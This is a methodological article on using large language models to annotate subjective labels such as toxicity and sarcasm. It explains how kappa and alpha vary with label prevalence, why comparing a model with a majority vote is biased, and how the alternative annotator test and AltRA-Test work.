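# Large language models as annotators of subjective labels: agreement with human majorities and sources of error

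## What is a subjective label, and how is agreement on it measured?

Text annotation, or coding, means giving every text in a collection a label from a fixed set. For example, a political scientist labels speeches as populist or not, and a moderation team labels comments as toxic or not. Researchers can then count the labels, and much social science depends on them. For a long time only people did this work. Some were human coders, usually researchers or trained assistants who read attentively under written rules. Others were crowd workers, who were recruited and paid online and usually got little training. In the past few years researchers have given more and more of the labelling to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They do this partly to save money. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace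 Human Coders?*, tested 59 inexpensive models and found that several of the best could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars.

Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its labels with the majority label, the one that most people who read a text chose for it. Even if the model's error rates stay fixed, it can look mediocre or good depending on how common the category is and which statistic the researcher reports.

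### One comment, from codebook to label

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many comments under news articles are toxic. She starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that coders follow when labeling. In her short codebook, a comment is toxic if it insults or demeans a person or a group, but harsh criticism of an idea or a piece of writing is not toxic. Codebooks for human coders are often pages long and include examples and rules for borderline cases.

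A comment on a journalist's article reads, "Only someone who has never had a real job could write this." Three coders label it separately. Two choose "toxic" because the comment demeans the journalist. The third reads it as criticism of the article, which the codebook allows, and chooses "not toxic". The majority label is therefore "toxic". Unless the researcher keeps the individual votes, the third coder's label is lost, even though that coder was not careless.

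To have a model label the comment, the researcher puts the comment and the same codebook into a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend putting the task description in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, and the text to be labelled in the user prompt. The model then generates the most likely continuation, which they warn may not be the correct label.

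Suppose a model replies, "This comment belittles the author's experience, so it is toxic." The researcher needs a category, so a small program has to map the sentence to one. This step can go wrong, since a program that only searches for "toxic" will also find it in "not toxic". Fang and colleagues describe the same problem with numerical scores, where one reply may be "two" and the next a whole sentence with a 2 in it. Their remedy is structured output, a setting that forces each reply into a fixed format, such as one whole number and an optional field for the reasoning.

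After the mapping, the model's label and the majority label are both "toxic", so the comment counts as an agreement. If the model had replied "not toxic", the researcher would have recorded an error, even though one of the three human coders also chose that label. In this field, an error is a difference from the reference label, here the majority label, and it does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

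### Objective and subjective labels

An objective label, such as whether a comment mentions a date, hardly needs three coders. When coders disagree on one, they have usually overlooked something or found a case the codebook doesn't cover, such as whether "last Tuesday" counts as a date. One more line in the codebook would settle such a case.

A subjective label is one that depends on interpretation, so careful readers can disagree about it even after discussion. Whether a comment is sarcastic is one example, because the reader has to infer what the writer meant and the words may support more than one answer. Haman defines sarcastic critique as positive language that the writer intends as criticism, typically exaggerated praise for weak evidence. One of the test posts congratulates a research team on a robust result that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". A reader who doesn't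 know that a finding should not depend on one participant may mistake this mockery for a compliment. Three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) all labelled the post sarcastic, and Haman checked the label. Of the 59 cheaper models, 12 agreed and the rest took the praise as sincere. No panel of human coders labelled these posts, so the example shows that recognising sarcasm requires inference, but not how much people would have disagreed.

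Subjectivity is a matter of degree, and a good codebook can make a label somewhat less subjective. In the running example from the guide by Fang and colleagues, annotators rate how specific a student's study goal is, on a scale from 0 to 2. This requires judgement, but four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached an agreement score above 0.85 in a pilot, with a clear rubric for each score and explicit cues in the texts. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because a coefficient alone cannot identify the cause. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task among the possible causes.

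### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to explain but hard to compare across studies because, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of categories and how often each is used. Two people who label at random will agree on half of the texts if there are two categories, but on only a third if there are three. If 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements, two coders who label at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of the utterances (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

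Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is raw agreement. Expected agreement is what two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that margin the annotators achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

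For example, a set of 1,000 comments might include 100 that are toxic by majority label. A model with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 would flag 80 of the 100 toxic comments and 90 of the 900 that are not toxic.

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Majority: not toxic | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

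The model and the majority agree on 80 + 810 = 890 of the 1,000 comments, so raw agreement is 0.89. The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two frequencies of "toxic" (0.10 for the majority, 0.17 for the model) plus the product of the two frequencies of "not toxic" (0.90 and 0.83), which is 0.017 + 0.747 = 0.764. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.126 / 0.236, or about 0.53.

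The correction for chance keeps a useless model from scoring well. A model that labels every comment "not toxic" agrees with the majority on 900 comments, so its raw agreement is 0.90, higher than that of the model in the table. Its expected agreement is also 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the F1 score

Kappa in Cohen's form needs two annotators who have both labelled every text. That suits the comparison of a model with a majority label. It does not suit a project in which seven crowd workers each label part of the collection. There researchers tend to use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

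alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It also handles ordered categories, because the researcher can make a disagreement between 0 and 2 count for more than one between 1 and 2. In the study-goal example, a model's first scores for ten conversations matched the expert's in three cases and were one point too high in the other seven. Fang and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.222, using squared distances between scores. One of the model's explanations described a goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although specificity was the codebook's only criterion. Repeated revisions of the prompt raised alpha to 0.894.

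A researcher can also add a model to the human pool as another annotator and calculate alpha for the mixed group, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does. Weighted kappa similarly measures agreement when there are only two annotators and the categories have an order. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses a version that weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ratings.

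Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa are nearly equivalent when two annotators label every text with unordered categories. James calls them mathematically equivalent in this case, but Cohen's expected agreement keeps each annotator's label frequencies separate, while Krippendorff's pools them. The difference is usually tiny (0.534 against 0.529 for the table above), but it can put the two scores on either side of a threshold. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) work through a case in which two coders label 150 uses of the word "okay". Cohen's version gives 0.672 and a pooled version 0.663, and many researchers in the field treated 0.67 as the minimum acceptable score. The gap widens when one annotator uses a label far more often than the other, because Cohen's formula then expects less agreement by chance. A model that flags much more than people do therefore scores slightly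 higher on kappa than on alpha.

Computer scientists often report a third measure, the F1 score, which treats the majority label as the truth. It is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of the model's flags that match the majority label. In the example, precision is 80 / 170 = 0.47 and the true-positive rate is 0.8, so F1 is 0.59. The calculation leaves out the 810 comments that neither side flagged and does not correct for chance. The empathy study reports F1 beside weighted kappa, partly to argue that scores of this type give too little information about subjective tasks.

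### Why kappa moves with prevalence

In a different collection, 500 of the 1,000 comments are toxic. The same model, flagging toxic and non-toxic comments at the same rates as before, flags 400 of the toxic comments and 50 of the others. Raw agreement falls from 0.89 to 0.85, but kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.70.

The model is the same in both cases, and only prevalence, the share of texts that belong to the category, has changed. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With 100 toxic comments, the model disagrees with the majority on 11% of the texts, which is almost half of the 23.6% expected by chance. With 500 toxic comments, it disagrees on more texts, 15%, but this is less than a third of the 50% expected by chance, so kappa is higher.

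Counting the flags leads to the same conclusion. When toxic comments are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because there are so many harmless comments. In the first collection, the 90 false alarms outnumber the 80 correct flags, so a flagged comment is more likely to be harmless than toxic. In the second collection, eight out of nine flags are correct. The table adds a third case, with only 10 toxic comments. The table's last column gives an adjusted kappa, equal to twice the raw agreement minus 1, which some researchers report as a remedy for the problem.

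| Toxic comments in 1,000 | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | F1 | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

F1 varies even more than kappa across the three rows. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, argues that accuracy, precision and F-scores do not allow a meaningful comparison of systems unless the researcher controls both the prevalence of the category and how often each system assigns it. The two rates, 0.8 and 0.1, are the same in every row because the example holds them fixed. Real collections with more toxic comments may also contain more blatant ones, and then the rates would change too.

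The effect appears regularly in published data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had people relabel texts from a series of political-science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement among the human coders exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. Each study contributed only 100 texts, so a single changed label can also change the coefficient substantially. If two coders each flag 7 of 100 texts and agree on 4 of those, kappa is 0.54. If one of them then changes a "no" to a "yes" that matches the other's label, kappa rises to 0.64.

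### High agreement with a kappa near zero

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. The study examined how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, then marked the links between steps. Three experts independently reviewed the labels for 25 logs and nearly always judged them "correct". Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the items on average, but their average kappa was 0.067.

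Both numbers are accurate. Two experts who each accept almost everything will agree on almost everything, whether or not they notice the same faults, so the agreement expected by chance is nearly as high as the observed agreement. Kappa then depends on whether they rejected the same labels, and mostly they did not. In four of the six pairwise comparisons, kappa is slightly below zero. With so few rejections, that can happen only if the two experts never rejected the same label.

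Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided verdicts and print a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) next to it, with an average of 0.853. They call it the more informative chance-corrected measure. For two categories its formula is

adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

and 2 × 0.926 − 1 is indeed 0.85. The formula is ordinary kappa with expected agreement fixed at one half, as if a guessing annotator tossed a fair coin for every item. The actual frequencies of the labels have dropped out. As Di Eugenio and Glass point out, this number does not correct for expected agreement at all. They still recommend printing it beside kappa, because a wide gap between the two alerts the reader to a skewed distribution. That is a sensible use. It is less sensible to let the adjusted figure replace kappa, since it holds no information that the raw percentage did not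 already hold.

Adjusted kappa hides how well annotators agree on the rare category. When 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a model that never flags a comment has a raw agreement of 0.90 and so an adjusted kappa of 0.80. Real annotators produce the same pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models judge whether a medical chatbot's answer told the patient to seek a laboratory test or a specialist. The models judged that hardly any answers did. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000, while OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375. Adjusted kappa would be 0.95 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second, ranking the pair with no detectable overlap on the rare label above the pair with some.

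Gwet's AC1, another coefficient that researchers use with skewed labels, gives a similar result by estimating chance agreement differently. With two categories, its estimate falls as one category becomes rarer, while kappa's rises. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. Both values correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, but chance agreement is about 79% under kappa and 21% under AC1.

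Whether a low kappa of this sort is an artefact depends on what the labels are for. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, which is useful because both coefficients can be low under skewed labels even when the annotators mostly match. In the study of AI agents, the main question was whether the model's labels were broadly acceptable. Three experts accepted nearly all of them, which is decent evidence that they were, though it is probably easier to approve an existing label than to produce the same one unprompted. The experts agreed very little, however, on which labels were faulty. Researchers looking for toxic or sarcastic comments normally need agreement on the rare category, so for them a kappa near zero is a real warning.

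### What counts as good agreement

Most papers translate the coefficient into a word, usually with cutoffs near 0.6 and 0.8. Values above 0.6 are "substantial" and values above 0.8 "almost perfect" on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, one of the many studies that use the scale, acknowledges that Landis and Koch called its divisions arbitrary. Content analysts more often follow Klaus Krippendorff, who in 1980 discounted values below 0.67, allowed tentative conclusions up to 0.8 and definite ones from there. According to Di Eugenio and Glass, Krippendorff considered this only a plausible standard that had emerged from his and his colleagues' work. Liu and colleagues treat 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and add that many texts require 0.80.

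The pass marks for kappa are conventions, and whether a model meets them can depend on how common the label is. In the toxic-comment example, a model with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 reaches the 0.6 pass mark when one comment in seven is toxic. It falls short at lower shares and passes at higher ones, up to and somewhat beyond an even split. It cannot reach 0.8 at any share. Sampling error also makes the result uncertain. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.421 for choices between two answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.335 to 0.505, which runs from "fair" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. James therefore asks for confidence intervals with every coefficient.

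A better threshold depends on how the labels will be used. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement their planned analysis needs, whether it is a comparison of groups or a prediction, and not to expect near-perfect agreement from a model where people agree only moderately. Some difficulties remain that no cut-off can resolve. A majority vote cancels out individual errors, which affects any comparison between a model's score and a single person's, and two sets of labels with equal kappa can lead to different research results. High agreement also does not prove that the labels measure what the researcher intended, since, as Artstein and Poesio remark, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

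### Report the counts

Printing the full table of counts next to any coefficient is a practical way to address most of these problems. A reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa, alpha, F1, precision and both error rates from the four counts 80, 20, 90 and 810, but can't recover the other measures from "kappa = 0.53" alone.

The counts matter most when the mix of test texts differs from that of the collection the researcher wants to label, as it often does. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the human-labelled test set across categories, so that common ones do not dominate the evaluation. This helps in estimating the error rates, but the model in the example would have a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced test set and only 0.53 on a collection where one comment in ten is toxic. A reader with the counts can divide 400 by 500 and 50 by 500 to recover the rates of 0.8 and 0.1, then recalculate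 kappa for another collection, provided the rates carry over. With more than two categories, the table needs a row for each reference label and a column for each label the model gave. The full table is worth including because a single coefficient cannot show that a model often mistakes sarcasm for praise but never for a question.

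## How should a model's agreement with the majority be compared with agreement among people?

Studies of model annotation often compare the rate at which two human coders agree with each other to the rate at which the model agrees with the coders' majority label. These rates are not comparable, because a majority label usually contains less random error than one coder's label. A model that is exactly as good as the coders will therefore appear to be better. A fair comparison scores the model and a coder against labels from the same group of people, excluding that coder.

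### What a majority vote does

Majority voting reduces the mistakes that coders make independently. If each coder gives the correct label 80% of the time, the majority label from three coders is correct 89.6% of the time, because two coders are rarely wrong about the same text. With five coders, it is correct 94.2% of the time.

An even number of coders can produce ties. With four coders, 15% of the texts split two against two, and if the researcher breaks those ties at random, the vote is correct 89.6% of the time, the same as with three coders. Counting every tie as "toxic" makes toxicity look more common, and dropping tied texts leaves an easier set on which everyone scores better. With more than two categories, even three coders need a tie-breaking rule, since each may choose a different label.

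All this assumes that a dissenting coder has made a mistake, which may not be true when the label is subjective. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that in hate-speech annotation, a single sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, is often the one who notices the offensive content. A majority vote discards that annotator's label, and a larger panel is more likely to discard the minority view. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic, a random panel of three will label it toxic 35% of the time, while a panel of 101 will do so about 2% of the time. The larger panel identifies the most common reading more reliably, but its majority label does not show that 40% of people disagree with that reading.

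### Three coders and an equally good model

A model that is exactly as accurate as human coders can look better than them when its agreement with their majority label is compared with their agreement with each other. Suppose three coders and a model each report an underlying yes/no label correctly 80% of the time, independently, and half of the texts are "yes". Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the texts. The majority label is correct 89.6% of the time, so the model agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74% of the texts. Kappa is 0.36 between two coders and 0.48 between the model and the majority.

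Comparing these two kinds of agreement can also make a model look as accurate as a human coder when it is worse. A model that is correct only 73% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of the texts, the same rate at which two coders agree with each other, but it would make over a third more errors than either coder.

Some researchers try to correct the comparison by scoring each coder against the majority too. If that majority includes the coder's own vote, the bias reverses and favors the coder. A coder then disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues choose the opposite label, which happens on 16% of the texts, so the coder scores 84%. A model would have to be correct 93% of the time to match that score.

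| Coders voting | Majority label is correct | Model agrees with majority | Coder agrees with majority that includes own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 84% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 81% |
| 7 | 97% | 78% | 81% |

Both biases shrink as the panel grows, but few projects pay for seven careful coders. The better remedy is to hold out one coder at a time and compare both that coder and the model with the remaining coders. In the example, the model and the held-out coder then each agree with any remaining coder on 68% of the texts, which is the correct result.

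Real texts show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares labels from 13 models and three doctoral students on samples from 14 political-science studies. In a supplementary analysis, scoring the models against the students' majority label, instead of against each student, raised alpha by 0.08 on average. The texts, codebooks and model labels stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the change of reference. Scoring the models' combined vote against individual students raised alpha by 0.07, so a vote across several models has the same unfair advantage over a single coder. The idealised example gives a larger gain, 0.12, probably because real coders tend to make errors on the same texts and a vote cancels only independent errors.

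### The alternative annotator test

Holding out a coder makes the comparison fair, but with a sample of 100 texts the result could still be partly due to chance. Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three annotators who label many of the same texts, and a record of who gave each label. For categorical labels, it works as follows.

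1. Set one annotator aside. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the held-out annotator's label.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and give the annotator a point if the reverse is true. In a tie, both get a point. The average number of points per text is each side's advantage probability.
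3. Choose a margin, ε. The null hypothesis is that the model's advantage probability is no higher than the annotator's minus ε. The alternative is that it is higher. A paired t-test decides between them, with t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where d is the annotator's average points minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across texts, and n is the number of texts. A sufficiently negative t rejects the null hypothesis.
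4. Repeat this for every annotator and adjust the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false rejections to 5% even when the tests depend on one another.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the test rejected the null hypothesis. The model passes if this is at least 0.5, which with three annotators means two of them.

The margin represents the savings in money and labour. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Expert labels cost more, so a researcher may accept a larger loss to avoid buying them. The model therefore gets the most leeway where the human labels are best.

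Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. In the three-coder example, the model and the held-out coder both have an advantage probability of 0.89, since most texts are ties. With 100 texts and a margin of 0.1, the expected t is −2.1, right at the adjusted test's threshold. With a margin of 0.2, it is −4.3, and the model passes easily. With no margin, a model as good as the coder would nearly always fail. In the experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

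A margin of 0.1 can admit a model whose accuracy is more than 10 points below the coders' accuracy. With three coders of accuracy h, a model of accuracy m, two balanced categories and independent errors, the gap between the advantage probabilities is (2h − 1) × (h − m). If the coders are right 80% of the time, a margin of 0.1 admits any model that is right more than 63% of the time. If they are experts who are right 95% of the time, a margin of 0.2 admits any model above 73%. A model close to these limits would usually fail with 100 texts, but it would pass with enough texts.

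Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Between 50 and 100 texts were often enough at a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at a margin of 0.1. The researchers recommend at least 30 texts per annotator because the t-test is unreliable with fewer.

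To rank models, they propose averaging the advantage probability over annotators. Ties raise this average, so it needs careful interpretation. In the three-coder example, a model as good as the coders scores 0.89 and a coin toss scores 0.74.

They also prove that an annotator who always gives the majority label gets the best possible score, an average of 1. If the held-out person also chose the majority label, the annotator and the person tie. If the person chose a minority label, removing them takes a vote away from that label, so the majority label still wins. The test therefore rewards a model for reproducing the most common reading, and a model that consistently gives a defensible minority reading will do badly.

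Rare categories distort this comparison, as they do raw agreement. In one dataset, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the majority scores were 5. A small model, Mistral 7B, passed on this criterion with an average advantage probability of 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models, because it was the only one that also gave mostly 5s. An annotator that always answered 5 would pass too. Weighting each text by the inverse frequency of its majority label, calculated without the held-out annotator, corrects this by making the rare labels count as much as the common one.

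### AltRA-Test

Many datasets do not fit the alternative annotator test because crowd workers may label only a few texts each, and some published datasets don't identify who assigned each label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not need the same people to label many texts. It compares whole panels and requires at least three human labels per text.

1. From a set of N texts, draw N texts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
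2. For each drawn text, pick three of its human labels. This is the human panel. Replace one of the three at random with the model's label to get the mixed panel.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Calculate the margin, which is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), or a tenth of the human disagreement. Larger panels get a proportionally smaller margin, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.
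5. Add the margin to the mixed alpha and subtract the human alpha. Repeat all the steps several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

This is a non-inferiority test, which the model passes if the data rule out a drop in alpha larger than the margin. The null hypothesis is that the mixed alpha plus the margin is no higher than the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.6, for example, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed alpha may fall to 0.56. A model that raises alpha also passes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* instead tests for equivalence, so a model that agrees with people much better than they agree with each other would fail. An equivalence test suits a study of how people differ, but not one that needs a single good label per text.

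In the three-coder example, the default margin is stricter than that of the alternative annotator test, because a model must be right more than 72% of the time to pass, rather than 63%. Omar and colleagues chose this margin using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. Among simulated models that were more accurate than the people, 88% passed with 100 texts and 98% with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed. Most of these simulations used four categories. With two categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", only 82% of the more accurate models passed, even with 200 texts. The usual advice to use about 100 texts is therefore optimistic for many subjective labels.

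Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Taking the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, though choosing the best method after seeing the results also makes passing by chance more likely. Models that passed with 300 texts typically needed about 110 to pass. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

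One image dataset came with independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test's verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for naming the object in a picture, where a correct answer exists, but it can't show that a pass means the same for sarcasm.

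A model can also pass the test for the whole pool of raters but fit some groups within it poorly. In a dataset of conversations that 123 people rated for safety, four models passed overall. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately within 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters, but with 13 tests per model, some narrow failures are likely by chance. Researchers who want to represent each group's reading need to test within each group, with at least three labels per text from every group.

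### Why passing says little when people barely agree

Both tests measure a model against the available people, so the standard is lower when those people are inconsistent. In one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, crowd workers sorted word associations into 16 types and agreed with one another only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 38% of the items and passed. In another dataset, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the items. It failed with a winning rate of zero, even though its margin over the people's agreement with one another was twice as large. Passing on word associations means that another crowd worker would not have been much better than GPT-4o, but the labels may still not be good enough to use.

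When human agreement is low, even a coin toss can pass the alternative annotator test. With two balanced categories, three equally accurate coders and independent errors, a coin falls within the test's margin whenever the human kappa is below twice that margin, which is 0.2 for the crowd-worker margin and 0.4 for the expert one. A coin would need a great many texts to pass near those limits, but far fewer when the coders themselves are close to guessing. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report human agreement with every result and, when it is low, to choose a small margin and label more texts.

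AltRA-Test has a similar weakness, because its margin grows with human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.05, replacing a third of the labels with random ones lowers it to about 0.02. This loss of 0.03 is smaller than the margin of 0.095, so random labels can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

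Even at that minimum, the verdict can depend on the choice of test. Omar and colleagues applied both tests, with a margin of 0.1 for the older one, to nine datasets that met the requirements of both. The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. The largest conflicts came from two datasets with a human alpha of 0.20. On irony, nine of 11 models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alternative annotator test. On the safety of conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the other test. Neither dataset has correct labels that could show which verdicts were right. When human agreement is this low, researchers would do better to clarify the codebook or train the coders before testing any model.

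### Errors that people and models share

Even when human agreement is high, neither test can check whether the labels are correct, because every label comes from the people or the model being compared. Suppose that 10 of 100 posts are sarcastic and that all the coders take them literally. A model that makes the same mistake agrees perfectly with the coders on those posts, while a model that recognises the sarcasm loses to the held-out coder on all ten. Those ten losses alone use up the entire 0.1 margin of the alternative annotator test.

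Omar and colleagues simulated a mild form of this problem. For each item they picked one wrong label as a lure, and annotators who made an error chose it half of the time. When both the people and the model followed the lure, AltRA-Test passed only 2% of the models that were worse than the people. When only the people followed it, the share of better models that passed fell from 100% to 91%. These results are reassuring about errors in the same direction, but each simulated annotator erred on different items, so the results do not cover the case in which everyone misreads the same post. To find such errors, a researcher needs evidence from outside the pool, such as the writer's account of what the post meant.

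## How closely do models match human labels in different categories?

When models label the same texts, their agreement with people usually depends more on the category than on the model. For example, models of very different sizes agree fairly well with crowd workers about which election posts promote conspiracy theories, but all of them agree poorly about which posts are satire.

### Conspiracy, hate speech, speculation and satire

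Those results come from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 97,696 posts from X that contained both "election" and "2024", and had six models label all of them: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B. All six are now at least a generation old. Each model received short definitions of five categories (conspiracy, hate speech, speculation, sensationalism and satire) and answered "true" or "false" for each, so a post could belong to several or none.

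Only 1,000 of the posts, drawn at random, have human labels. The researchers recruited 34 experienced crowd workers in the United States and gave them the same definitions. Three workers labeled each post, and their majority label is the reference. Averaged over the six models, kappa with this majority was 0.60 for conspiracy, 0.38 for hate speech, 0.30 for speculation and about 0.21 for satire. The satire figure is less certain because the published table lists identical values for satire and sensationalism, probably due to a misprint in at least one column. The separate results for groups of models fit these values for satire but not for sensationalism, so it is safest to leave sensationalism out of any comparison.

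Larger or more expensive models did not match human labels much better. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two smallest, had the highest kappa on speculation (0.37). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost the most, had the lowest kappa on conspiracy (0.56) and hate speech (0.28). It also flagged more posts than the other models in nearly every category.

The models caught most of the posts that the crowd had called speculation, but they also applied the label to many posts that the crowd had not. Wang and colleagues emphasise recall (the true-positive rate), which was highest for speculation when three models voted, at 85%, compared with 81% for conspiracy, 64% for hate speech and 49% for satire. Kappa for speculation was still only about 0.3 because the models overused the label. Individual models called between 33% and 59% of all posts speculation.

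Voting among models improved agreement with the crowd only slightly. Groups of three averaged a kappa of 0.62 for conspiracy, 0.43 for hate speech, 0.31 for speculation and 0.23 for satire, which was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the average single model. No group of three did better on speculation than Llama 3.1 8B alone, and groups of five did slightly worse than groups of three. This is probably because the models tended to disagree with the crowd on the same posts. On speculation, the average kappa between two models was 0.58, almost twice their kappa with the crowd.

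The crowd's labels are noisy too. Two workers agreed at an average kappa of 0.43 on conspiracy, 0.32 on hate speech, 0.21 on speculation and 0.16 on satire, and the categories rank in the same order for the models. This noise limits the score any model can reach. Under the assumptions of the idealised three-coder example, even a perfect model would match the majority label at only about 0.64 when workers agree at 0.21, and at about 0.84 when they agree at 0.43. The models reached less than half of the limit on speculation and about 70% of it on conspiracy, so noise in the crowd's labels explains only part of the difference between the two categories.

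### Feelings, judgements and appreciations

Models can agree with a trained linguist as little as they do with three crowd workers, even though the linguist should be a steadier reference. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examines evaluative language, the words speakers use to express feelings and opinions. It uses three categories from appraisal theory, a linguistic account of such language: affect (the speaker's emotions), judgement (people's behaviour and character) and appreciation (the qualities of things). A senior researcher labelled 440 sentences from 22 TED talks, and the team compared these labels with those of three open models, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

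Agreement was highest for affect, where Llama reached an alpha of 0.47, and mostly lowest for judgement, where Llama and Qwen both scored 0.23. The models recognised 84% to 90% of the sentences that the researcher had labelled as affect, but only 16% to 22% of those the researcher had labelled as judgement. They labelled many of these judgement sentences as affect.

Judgement and appreciation are hard to tell apart because the same adjective can belong to either category, depending only on what it describes. Two students who had trained in the theory for a semester disagreed about one sentence from the talks, "I think it's been a weird 100 years". One chose judgement, perhaps because "weird" often describes people. The other chose appreciation, which is correct under the theory because the speaker is assessing a period of time.

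The team also trained Qwen further on the researcher's labels. Its F1 score for detecting evaluative sentences rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but its F1 score for affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17. The trained version could assign several categories to one sentence, which is a harder task, so the training alone does not explain the drop.

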